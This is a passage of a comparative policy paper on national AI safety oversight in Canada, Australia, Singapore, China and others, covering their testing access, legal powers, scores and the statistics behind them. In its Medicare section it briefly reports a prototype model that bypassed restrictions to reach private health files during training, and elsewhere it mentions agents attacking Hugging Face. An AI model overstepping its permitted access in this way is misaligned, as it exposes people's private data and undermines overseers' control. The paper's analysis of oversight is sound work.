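Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, with C$50 million for the first five years. The institute has no statute of its own and no regulatory powers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. In the first, the research charity CIFAR gives grants to academics, who have studied subjects such as misinformation and AI-generated material in the courts. In the second, the government chooses the projects and works on them with the National Research Council, a public research body. The institute had started 13 of these projects, including work on deepfakes and AI agents.

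The briefing gives no staff total, and a headcount would not mean much because outsiders do so much of the work. The institute is more like a research fund than like Britain's testing team. Its researchers can study deepfakes or minority dialects with models that anyone can buy, so early access would make little difference to much of their work.

Cohere is the only developer that the briefing names as a partner, and it signed a memorandum of understanding on safety research and testing. It is Canada's best-funded developer of language models and sells mainly to businesses, including the Royal Bank of Canada. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reports that Cohere's partnership with the federal government also covers "transforming" government operations with AI. Canada therefore hopes to use Cohere's products while its institute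 studies their safety, and officials may not want to publicise a serious flaw. Cohere's models are also well behind the frontier, so Canada would learn little about the most dangerous models even if it had complete access to Cohere's.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute lists joint testing with foreign counterparts among its tasks, and in July 2026 it published advice on what evaluators should disclose about their methods. Neither its account of its work nor the minister's briefing mentions testing any model before its release.

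### The bill that died in Ottawa

Canada came close to having much stronger powers. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The Act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered a company to stop using or offering it. Fines for the worst offences would have reached C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was higher. The government later proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems. On the scale used here, Canada would have scored 2 for both legal basis and power to act, at least for the systems the law covered.

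Critics complained that officials had consulted too few people and had left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. They also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would have policed it. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended the session, so the bill lapsed.

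Trudeau's departure had nothing to do with AI, so the bill's failure is poor evidence that liberal economies resist regulation. But the bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years, and a less contentious one might have passed in that time. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, put more emphasis on adoption and did not want to revive the bill unchanged. Canada does not appear to have brought any replacement into force.

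Canada has been much busier abroad. In September 2026 Solomon hosted a meeting of ministers on AI safety, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Solomon also discussed a new AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In November, Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reported that Canada had joined another declaration, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies' signatures may make it harder for them to refuse a Canadian request to test their models, but Canada still has no legal right to do so.

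### Australia's institute

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 as a new part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its funding is A$29.9 million over four years, with only A$3.5 million for the first, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Other published figures differ slightly. The institute advises the government and does not regulate. Kate Conroy, who previously led AI work for the air force, runs it. Her team includes people from the British institute and Google DeepMind. The government was still recruiting in early 2026 and did not give a staff total.

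In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, told a conference that Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month. His speech (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*) is the strongest evidence that Australia might have early access, but it is fairly weak. He said the institute worked "with technical partners", without naming them or the models, and did not claim that any test took place before release. The institute's listed technical partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. With their help, a team could do a lot of useful testing through an ordinary customer account.

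Anthropic signed a memorandum with Australia on 1 April 2026. In the published text (Australian Government, 2026), the two sides agree to technical exchanges with the institute about emerging capabilities and risks. Most of the rest concerns energy, data centres, start-ups and skills. The memorandum has no legal effect and does not promise access to unreleased models. *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a broader commitment, saying it would take part in joint safety evaluations. The company may well do so, but the memorandum does not oblige it to.

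### The Medicare incident and the new regulator

Australia considered compulsory "guardrails" for AI in 2024, then decided to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. An incident at OpenAI changed the government's mind. In June 2026, a prototype model searched an Australian health statistics portal for information during training, bypassed the restrictions and reached a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and then wrote to a general email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

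A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties responded first. It wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October with two proposals, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them.

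The second idea is clever because Australia has plenty of land and potential for renewable energy, which developers want. OpenAI is involved in a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. But the condition would bind only companies that train models in Australia. A developer could train in Texas and use its Australian data centre to serve customers, without any obligation to the security agencies.

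On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier companies operating in Australia, with the power to impose significant penalties. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, lists the main duties. Companies would have to:

- assess the risks of their models
- keep security controls in place during both development and deployment
- allow independent evaluation
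- publish their safety frameworks
- report incidents quickly

The requirement for independent evaluation could give Australia much better access to models or hardly any, depending on who evaluates them and when. If the institute evaluated models before release, Australia would have a right that Britain lacks. If the developer could hire an outside firm and send the regulator its report several weeks after launch, officials might never examine an unreleased model themselves.

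The duty to report incidents addresses what happened in June more directly, since the prototype was still in training. Even OpenAI told the parliamentary committee that it would support compulsory reporting.

None of this is law yet. The government has not set a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Britain made a similar promise in 2024 and has not yet kept it. The Australian government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the incident, but Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) shows that some were only to "consider" measures such as compulsory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

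### Singapore's testing tools

In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had set up two years earlier, its AI safety institute. The institute has about A$11 million a year, according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). This is more than the Australian institute's annual average of roughly A$7.5 million, although Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population. The institute researches how to test AI and make it safer. It has no regulatory powers, and Singapore has no statute on frontier models.

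Companies are more likely to meet the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body that the Infocomm Media Development Authority set up in June 2023. The authority both promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industry. The foundation looks after AI Verify, a free testing toolkit, which a company uses in four steps:

1. It installs the software on its own computers, so its model and data stay in the building.
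2. It runs technical tests. The original version tested a system's fairness, its robustness, and how well people could explain its decisions.
3. It answers questions about its procedures, such as who is responsible for the system, and records the evidence.
4. It gets a report, which it may show to customers or keep to itself.

The toolkit sets no minimum standard, so no company passes or fails. A second tool, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024 and tests language models with a combination of standard tests and red teaming.

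Firms can also join the foundation. Ordinary members contribute code and ideas, while "premier" members, which included Google, IBM and Microsoft from the start, help to set its priorities. The foundation's 2025 assurance pilot went further than self-testing by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. A testing firm might, for example, check whether a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports leaves out something important.

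The system is good at helping a bank or hospital decide whether to trust a product, but it gives officials almost no information about whether a new frontier model could help someone make a weapon. Developers also do not have to use it. Google and Microsoft have an obvious conflict of interest, because they help to steer a body whose tools may test products built on their own models. The foundation publishes its code, so outsiders can at least check the tests.

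Singapore can offer foreign developers expertise in Asian languages and cultures. In late 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and a Singaporean programme. These models were already public too, but developers might eventually want such help before a launch.

Singapore does not fit the market-type explanation neatly. By Witt and colleagues' measure, its institutions are closer to Britain's than to Japan's, but its AI oversight is much more like Japan's. Prabhakar and colleagues also group Singapore with Japan, as countries that make extensive use of coordination and guidance for industry. But in Singapore a state agency created the body that brings firms together, and many of those firms are foreign multinationals. This looks more like Schmidt's state-influenced capitalism than coordination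 through an independent business association.

| Measure | Canada | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal basis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Power to act on findings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Canada and Australia score 1 for legal basis because of their memoranda with Cohere and Anthropic. Singapore relies on general guidance and does not seem to have a comparable agreement on testing. All three scores for independence are generous, because the departments or agencies that oversee the work also promote the industry. Australia's score for access would rise to 1 if the models Charlton mentioned turned out to be unreleased.

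### A second route through the network

A government that cannot get a model from its developer might get it, or at least the test results, from another government. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name fits fairly well, because members try to improve the science of testing AI. They have no arrangement for pooling their access to models.

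The first three joint tests reflect this purpose. In the first, Britain, the United States and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how small differences in method affected the results. The second involved more members and ten languages, with Canada contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It tested whether the safeguards of two openly published models worked as well in other languages as in English. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in the other languages. The third tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

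Public models suited these exercises because every team could run the same one without asking permission. Smaller institutes gained experience they could use if a developer ever gave them access to a model before its release, but they learned nothing about any unreleased model.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains why the British and American institutes might keep their most useful findings from the other institutes in the network. She says they should hold information back for now if it could contain a company's secrets, or if a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. They should normally share everything else.

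| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of capabilities, results shared after a model's release |
| Hold back from the network | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers |

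Companies give the two institutes access voluntarily, and a leak to a competitor could end that access. Test results are also sensitive in themselves. A hostile government that saw a report of a model being unexpectedly good at a dangerous task would learn where to direct its own research, and a criminal could use the testers' methods to draw out the same abilities.

These are good reasons for caution, but that caution keeps the findings from the other members when they would be most useful. Canadian officials who receive results after a launch can still warn hospitals and power companies, but can no longer ask the developer to wait. Thurnherr notes that companies' goodwill might matter less if the British and American institutes gained powers to compel disclosure. A British law granting those powers might therefore help Canada and Australia indirectly, although leaks would remain a risk.

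Developers also have an interest in some sharing. The Logic reported in 2024 that leading companies had pushed the institutes to work together to avoid having to submit to all of them. A company might accept one thorough British or American test if the other governments agreed to rely on the conclusions, but those governments would then have to trust a test they had not seen.

Thurnherr acknowledges that information too sensitive for the whole network might still go to particular allies. Canada and Australia have an advantage over Singapore here because both belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, the United States and New Zealand. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) mentions using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, but Canada and Britain are only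 "exploring" coordinated evaluations. Australia's agreement with Britain, signed in May 2026, covers shared expertise and joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

The alliance also complicates the comparison of market types, because its five members are all on Hall and Soskice's list of liberal market economies, and Ireland is the only other country on it. If Canada and Australia do start receiving confidential results, the alliance will be a more likely reason than their type of economy. They would still depend on Britain having results to share, and in September 2026 the US government asked two developers to make even Britain wait.

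## The cases side by side: does market type predict oversight?

Market type predicts the form of AI oversight a little better than its strength. Britain and the United States, the two countries with regular access to unreleased models, are both liberal economies, but so are Canada and Australia, which have no such access. The EU has the strongest legal powers, and its members include economies of both types. With so few countries, chance could easily have produced even the clearest of these differences.

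### The scores

The table shows scores as of early December 2026. For Germany and France, the main score covers national bodies, and the score in brackets covers the oversight each country has through the EU.

| Case | Access | Legal basis | Power to act on findings | Independence | Capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (liberal) | 2: regular, deep tests before release | 1: voluntary agreements | 0: advice only | 1: ministers can redirect testers | 2: more than 100 specialists | 6 |
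| United States (liberal) | 2: agreements with five developers | 1: voluntary federal schemes | 2: has restricted a model through export controls | 1: officials control testing and publication | 1: small civilian team | 7 |
| Canada (liberal) | 0: no known test before release | 1: memorandum with Cohere | 0: advice only | 1: inside the industry department | 1: relies heavily on outside researchers | 3 |
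| Australia (liberal) | 0: no confirmed test before release | 1: memorandum with Anthropic | 0: new regulator not yet law | 1: inside the industry department | 1: small, new team | 3 |
| Germany (coordinated) | 0: no known test before release (EU: 1) | 0: no agreement (EU: 2) | 0: advice only (EU: 2) | 1: run by ministries and agencies (EU: 1) | 1: relies on existing agencies (EU: 1) | 2 (EU: 7) |
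| Japan (coordinated) | 0: no known test before release | 1: duty to cooperate, no penalty | 0: guidance and publicity | 1: government body that also promotes AI | 1: about 30 staff in March | 3 |
| France (ambiguous) | 0: no known test before release (EU: 1) | 0: no known agreement (EU: 2) | 0: advice only (EU: 2) | 1: steered partly by the economy ministry (EU: 1) | 1: some published tests (EU: 1) | 2 (EU: 7) |
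| South Korea (unclassified) | 0: no known test before release | 1: statute, but fines on hold | 1: correction orders, mostly on hold | 1: inside a public laboratory | 1: has helped test a small Korean model | 4 |
| Singapore (unclassified) | 0: no known test before release | 0: guidance only | 0: advice only | 1: close to an agency that promotes industry | 1: research and testing tools | 2 |
| European Union (mixed) | 1: one agency has tested a restricted model | 2: duties backed by fines | 2: can withdraw a model | 1: part of the Commission | 1: safety unit of about 40 | 7 |

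A few of these scores could reasonably be different. Japan scores 0 for access because its agencies received Mythos to defend their networks, whereas the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the model itself. The difference between those two uses is small. Japan's 1 for capacity is generous and is based mainly on its part in joint tests with other countries. South Korea gets 1 for power to act because its ministry can still intervene after serious harm, but a stricter reader could give it 0 until the grace period ends.

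Canada and Australia, both liberal market economies, have the same score on all five measures as Japan, a coordinated one. Canada also scores four points lower than the United States, another liberal economy. Market type therefore seems unlikely to be the main influence on the strength of oversight.

The ranking of the two types depends on how one counts EU law. The four liberal economies average 4.75. The two coordinated economies, Germany and Japan, average 2.5 on their national scores, but 5 if Germany gets credit for the powers of the EU's AI Office.

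Neither prediction about strength fits the cases well. If trust between firms and the state led to openness, Germany and Japan should score higher on access than the liberal economies. They don't, but this is only a weak test because neither country has a leading frontier developer. The shielding prediction was that coordinated economies would do worse on independence and power to act. But every case scores 1 on independence, and while Germany's national bodies and Japan score 0 on power to act, so do three of the four liberal economies.

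The independence scores are uniform partly because the scale is coarse. The British institute still publishes and the American centre has stopped, but both score 1 because politicians can redirect them. A finer scale would separate the two, but it would require knowing more about what happens inside each government.

### Form

The theory predicted that liberal economies would oversee AI through separate contracts, disclosure and the courts, while coordinated economies would work through business associations. All four liberal economies fit this prediction so far. Their institutes deal with developers one at a time, California requires disclosure, and none of the four lets an industry association write the rules for frontier models.

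This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Japan also has its own memorandum with Anthropic. A government that wants something from a foreign company has to ask that company, whatever type of economy the government's own country has. Separate agreements may therefore reflect where the developers are based as much as how a country's firms usually behave.

Japan fits the coordinated pattern fairly well, since it develops guides with dozens of organisations and avoids imposing penalties. Germany is harder to judge. A detailed statute governs frontier models there, which should count against the theory, but the statute is European law and stricter than Germany wanted. Japan is therefore the only coordinated economy that clearly fits, and one country is too few to establish a pattern.

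The unclassified countries, Singapore and South Korea, further weaken the case that market type predicts oversight, since neither oversees AI as its institutions would suggest. If Australia legislates for its new regulator and Britain enacts its cybersecurity clause, two of the four liberal economies will also have moved towards direct regulation.

### A test with eight countries

Fisher's exact test gives a rough idea of how easily chance could produce these differences. It suits very small groups because it counts every possible arrangement of the results instead of relying on an approximation that needs a large sample.

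Two of the four liberal economies, Britain and the United States, have regular access before release (a score of 2). None of Germany, France, Japan and South Korea does. If market type had nothing to do with access, all 28 possible pairs of the eight countries would be equally likely to be the two with access. Both countries are liberal in six of those pairs, and both come from the other group in another six, which would be an equally uneven split. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 12 in 28, or about 0.43.

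This probability is called the p-value, or p. Researchers often look for a p below 0.05 before treating a difference as unlikely to be due to chance. Here p is 0.43, so a split at least this uneven would occur in more than two of every five random draws.

The same calculation for legal powers points the other way:

| Outcome | Liberal economies | Other economies | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular access before release | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.43 |
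| Enforceable law on frontier models, including EU law | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.43 |
| The same, once South Korea's fines begin | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.14 |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model, including EU law | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |

The lowest p-value among these results, 0.14, is still above the usual threshold, and it depends on several choices. South Korea already has its statute, so three countries could count today if law on paper is enough. Excluding EU law would leave only South Korea and raise p to 1. Counting California's law as American would put one liberal economy in the "yes" column and raise p to 0.49.

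The result for access is just as fragile. If France turned out to have regular access under a confidential arrangement, p would rise from 0.43 to 1.

A high p-value does not prove that market type is irrelevant. With four countries on each side, only a perfect split, four against none, would give a value below 0.05 (about 0.03), so a real but moderate influence would almost certainly go undetected. If the coordinated side includes only Germany and Japan, the only two of the four that Hall and Soskice called coordinated, even a perfect split gives 0.067.

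### Overlapping cases and disputed groups

Fisher's test treats each country as a separate piece of evidence, but Germany and France are not separate on legal powers, since both get their score from the same law and the same regulator. Merging them into one case leaves the two-sided p-values at 0.43 and 0.14, because p can take only a few values with so few cases. The loss of evidence does show in the one-sided test, which counts only splits in the observed direction. Its p-value for legal powers after South Korea's fines begin doubles from 0.07 to 0.14.

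The other countries influence one another too. Bartha describes a school of research called variegated capitalism, which holds that dominant economies shape how others develop. It criticises comparisons like Hall and Soskice's for ignoring international influences on national economies. These influences are visible in AI oversight. Several governments modelled their institutes on Britain's, and in 2026 decisions in Washington interrupted access to American models in other countries. Because the eight countries copy each other and depend on the same few companies, they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would.

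The grouping is also open to dispute. France and South Korea are in the second group only because they are not liberal, so the test compares liberal economies with all the others. Singapore is not in the test. Adding it to the non-liberal group would lower the p-value for access from 0.43 to 0.17, while adding it to the liberal group, which its institutions more closely resemble, would give 0.44. Farkas's classification would put Britain, which has the best access in Europe, in the same cluster as France and Germany, which both score zero.

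Total scores also depend on how much each measure counts. With equal weights, the United States and the EU have 7 and Britain has 6. Someone worried about finding dangers before release would count access and capacity double, which gives Britain and the United States 10 and the EU 9. Someone worried about a developer that ignores warnings would instead count legal basis and power to act double, which gives the EU 11, the United States 10 and Britain 7. Both worries are reasonable, so a ranking would mostly reflect the priorities of the person who made it.

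### Existing comparisons

No published study appears to test whether market type explains what safety institutes can do. Several studies address related questions, but they mostly compare documents.

Prabhakar and colleagues provide the most careful framework, which covers policy up to 15 August 2026. They divide national policy into five categories and 25 criteria, such as red teaming, enforceability and institutional capacity. An evaluator scores each part of a criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and must cite the provision behind the score. All five categories have equal weight by default, so that nobody can adjust the weights after seeing who benefits.

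The framework does not yet have a full set of scores, and Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate only one part of it, legal status and force. The EU and South Korea would each get 5 for their AI statutes, and Singapore would get 2 for its detailed but non-binding guidance. South Korea gets only 1 out of 2 for legal basis in the table above, but the two judgements are compatible because the framework assesses written policy and deliberately leaves out enforcement.

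Any comparison of access could use their method's rule for missing evidence. If a search finds convincing evidence that a provision is absent, the evaluator gives the lowest score, but if the evidence is merely missing, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable". Several of the table's zeros for access, especially France's, are cases of missing evidence. Governments have good reasons to keep some testing secret, so those zeros are less certain than Canada's 0 for power to act.

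Kumar and colleagues looked more directly at economic institutions. They coded 24 AI policy documents from 2018 to 2025, covering the EU, the United States, China and economies in the Indo-Pacific, on four dimensions: how each government allocates social risks, who has regulatory authority, how policy deals with labour, and how far institutions put ethical principles into practice. They turned the codes into simple indices and found five models:

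- rights-based: the EU
- market-driven: the United States
- state-centric: China
- hybrid: Australia, Japan and Singapore
- developmental: India

They conclude that long-established political and economic institutions drive the differences. But four of the five models contain a single jurisdiction, so anything else distinctive about the United States or China could explain its placement equally well. The hybrid group is more informative, and it fits poorly with the market-type explanation because it puts Australia, a liberal economy, with Japan, a coordinated one, and separates Australia from the United States. Australia and Japan also have equal scores in the table, although the scores measure something quite different.

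The closest thing to a direct test is a master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Regulering af kunstig intelligens i EU, USA og Kina* (Boddum, 2024). It applies Hall and Soskice's theory to the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's rules on generative AI. Boddum treated the EU as coordinated, the United States as liberal and China as state capitalist, and found that each one's approach to regulation was deeply rooted in its economic system.

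Events since then have weakened the American part of this argument. Trump revoked Biden's order and later signed one with a different approach to testing, but the American economy did not change type. If both orders count as typical of a liberal economy, the theory is too loose to predict much, and if only one does, something else must explain the other. Boddum left out Britain for lack of space but noted that comparing two liberal economies would be interesting. That comparison would have been the harder test, because the theory predicts that Britain and the United States will be similar.

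A larger sample gives the theory little support either. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* analysed the language of 56 national AI strategies, scoring how far each stressed ethics and regulation over growth and innovation, and how much it stressed practical delivery. The strategies fell into four groups, and the English-speaking countries did not form a group of their own. The theory might have led us to expect one, since all four liberal economies compared here are largely English-speaking. But governments write strategies partly to appeal to investors and voters, and a government that writes about growth can still build a very good testing team.

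### China's review before release

China is outside Hall and Soskice's classification, and the state has a much larger role in its economy than in any of the other cases. It is also the only case that requires a review before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. China is therefore a useful check on the idea that strong legal powers come from either type of market economy.

The review rests on rules for generative AI issued in 2023. They apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The main steps are:

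1. The company assesses its service against official safety requirements, including tests of its answers and training data.
2. It files the results with the cyberspace office where it is based.
3. Local and national officials review the filing. If they accept it, the national regulator adds the service to a public list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app locally. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the full filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 apps and functions had registered. In September and October alone, 133 services completed the full filing, or about two a day. Britain's institute has tested roughly one model a month. China spreads the work over many local offices,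 but its reviews can hardly be as deep as a thorough evaluation of a frontier model.

China's current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it is hard to avoid once regulators use it to judge filings. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and it must correctly refuse at least 95% of 300 questions taken from a larger bank of prohibited ones. Reviewers also check 4,000 items of training data by hand.

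A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are biased or politically awkward, but it would be alarming if they contained working instructions for a biological weapon, because a single such answer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. An average pass mark is a sensible check on the general quality of a chatbot's answers but a poor way to find a rare and catastrophic ability.

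In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the standard's earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It named more than 30 risks that officials had in mind. Some would be familiar in Europe, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concerned how a model should answer questions about Chinese history and the political system.

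Regulators' priorities seem to have changed only slowly. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, in which people close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Misuse for biological or chemical weapons received comparatively little attention, and the developers mostly treated safety as complying with the rules. In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed tougher enforcement mainly to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular industries.

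There are signs of broader interest. China launched an association of research bodies in February 2025 as its counterpart to the safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities were building a safety benchmark for models, partly to deal with data leaks and false answers. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a state-backed testing body has added frontier risks to its own benchmark, and that the standards committee now has a working group on AI safety.

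China may already have the engineers to do more. Graylin and colleagues point to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models and has built a testing platform covering hundreds of benchmarks. But they found little public evidence that it can demand a private company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators accept a filing. It also develops models that compete with the ones it might test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the bodies that do have authority, in both China and the United States, lack the specialised ability to evaluate frontier models.

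On the same five measures, China would score 1 for access, because its reviews before release are regular but mainly concern content. It would score 2 for legal basis, because filing is compulsory, and 2 for power to act, because officials can suspend a service. Independence and capacity would each score 1. The total would be 7, the same as for the United States and the EU, although Chinese reviewers, American testers and European regulators may be looking for very different things.

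The compulsory review also has gaps. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they probably wouldn't cover an accident during an internal test, like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that only published a model's weights for download could also argue that it was not providing a service.

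Still, China has already persuaded its developers to accept a review before launch, the step Western governments have found hardest. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that regulators could use the same registration and self-assessment rules for frontier risks if they became worried about such risks. They could keep the filing system much as it is, but they would need new tests and more expert reviewers, and would have to extend the rules to models that companies use internally.

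## Other explanations for the differences

Britain has access to unreleased models and Canada does not, although both are liberal economies, so market type cannot explain this difference. Five other factors might better explain the differences between countries: where developers are based, how large a country's market is, what its intelligence agencies can offer, how its political system works, and how much influence business has over its leaders. Developer location and intelligence ties explain access to unreleased models fairly well, and market size helps to explain the EU's legal powers. None of the five factors fits all ten cases, and market type might still matter indirectly if it influences where frontier developers arise.

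### Where the developers are

A government has more leverage over a company on its own territory, because it can restrict the company's exports, buy its products, and decide whether its foreign engineers get visas. *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation* (Jacobides, Gawer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI rules reflect geopolitics and each country's domestic political economy. According to a summary from Evolution Ltd, the paper distinguishes "supplier states", which seek global influence by producing generative AI, from the majority, "adopter states", which concentrate on using it. We would therefore expect the United States to have the best access to frontier models and the most control over them, and most other countries to regulate how people use them.

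The events of June 2026 fit this well. Washington's order of 12 June concerned foreign users, but *Programmable Sovereignty* reports that Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide rather than build the required access controls in the time allowed. About two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Some early users, including Cisco, kept a preview version throughout, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The European Commission complained but could do nothing more.

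Location may also explain why soft law is common in both types of economy. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) puts Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore in one group of "middle powers". Most of the powerful AI companies they deal with are foreign, and they favour soft law and international harmonisation. (Amazon and Microsoft, which probably prefer soft law too, were among the companies that gave the project support or advice.)

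Britain's access is the main exception. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives ministers some leverage over one leading developer, but its parent company is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU and South Korea are also partial exceptions, because they have laws on the models themselves even though they mostly use frontier models from other countries.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) raises a different objection, that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by mediating between great powers that cannot verify each other's AI capabilities. Mediation may help them influence international standards, but neither South Korea nor Singapore seems to have used it to obtain an unreleased model.

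The table shows why location and market type are so hard to separate. It covers access through national bodies only.

| | Leading developers owned there | Leading developers owned elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | United States: regular access | United Kingdom: regular access. Canada and Australia: none known |
| Coordinated, ambiguous or unclassified | No case | Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore: none known |

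A coordinated economy with a leading developer of its own would be the ideal test of whether developers' location or market type better explains the differences. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht thinks other democracies could offer American developers better conditions than Washington does, though he admits it would not be easy. If a leading developer moved to Japan and soon began showing officials its unreleased models, location would look like the deciding factor. If Japanese officials still only wrote general guidance after the move, market type would look more important than it does now.

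### The size of the market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow around the world. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argued that this ability requires not only a large market but also capable regulators and a willingness to make strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers, and companies must find it easier to sell one product everywhere than to make a special version for Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

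Bradford's theory predicts strong rules in the EU and weaker ones in small markets. The EU's scores for legal basis and power to act fit this prediction, and most of the leading American developers have signed its Code of Practice. Japan has a large market and no penalties, but this does not contradict the theory, which allows for a government that chooses not to be strict. Australia may be harder to explain, because if developers obey its planned regulator, a fairly small market will have been enough to make them comply.

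Frontier models meet Bradford's last condition only in part. Training is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so a change it makes to satisfy the AI Office may reach customers everywhere. Developers can much more easily vary releases by region. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some of their latest models in Europe. The EU's large market should therefore give it more influence over how companies test and document ordinary commercial models than over access to restricted ones.

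Anthropic's dealings with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are consistent with this. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said in response that the AI Office would have the powers to secure access from August "if needed". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic made its offer two months before those powers took effect. It may still have acted with them in mind.

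ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, but not to the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's institute did not have 5.1 either. Neither Europe's market nor Britain's good relations with developers had secured access to 5.1, which again favours location as the explanation.

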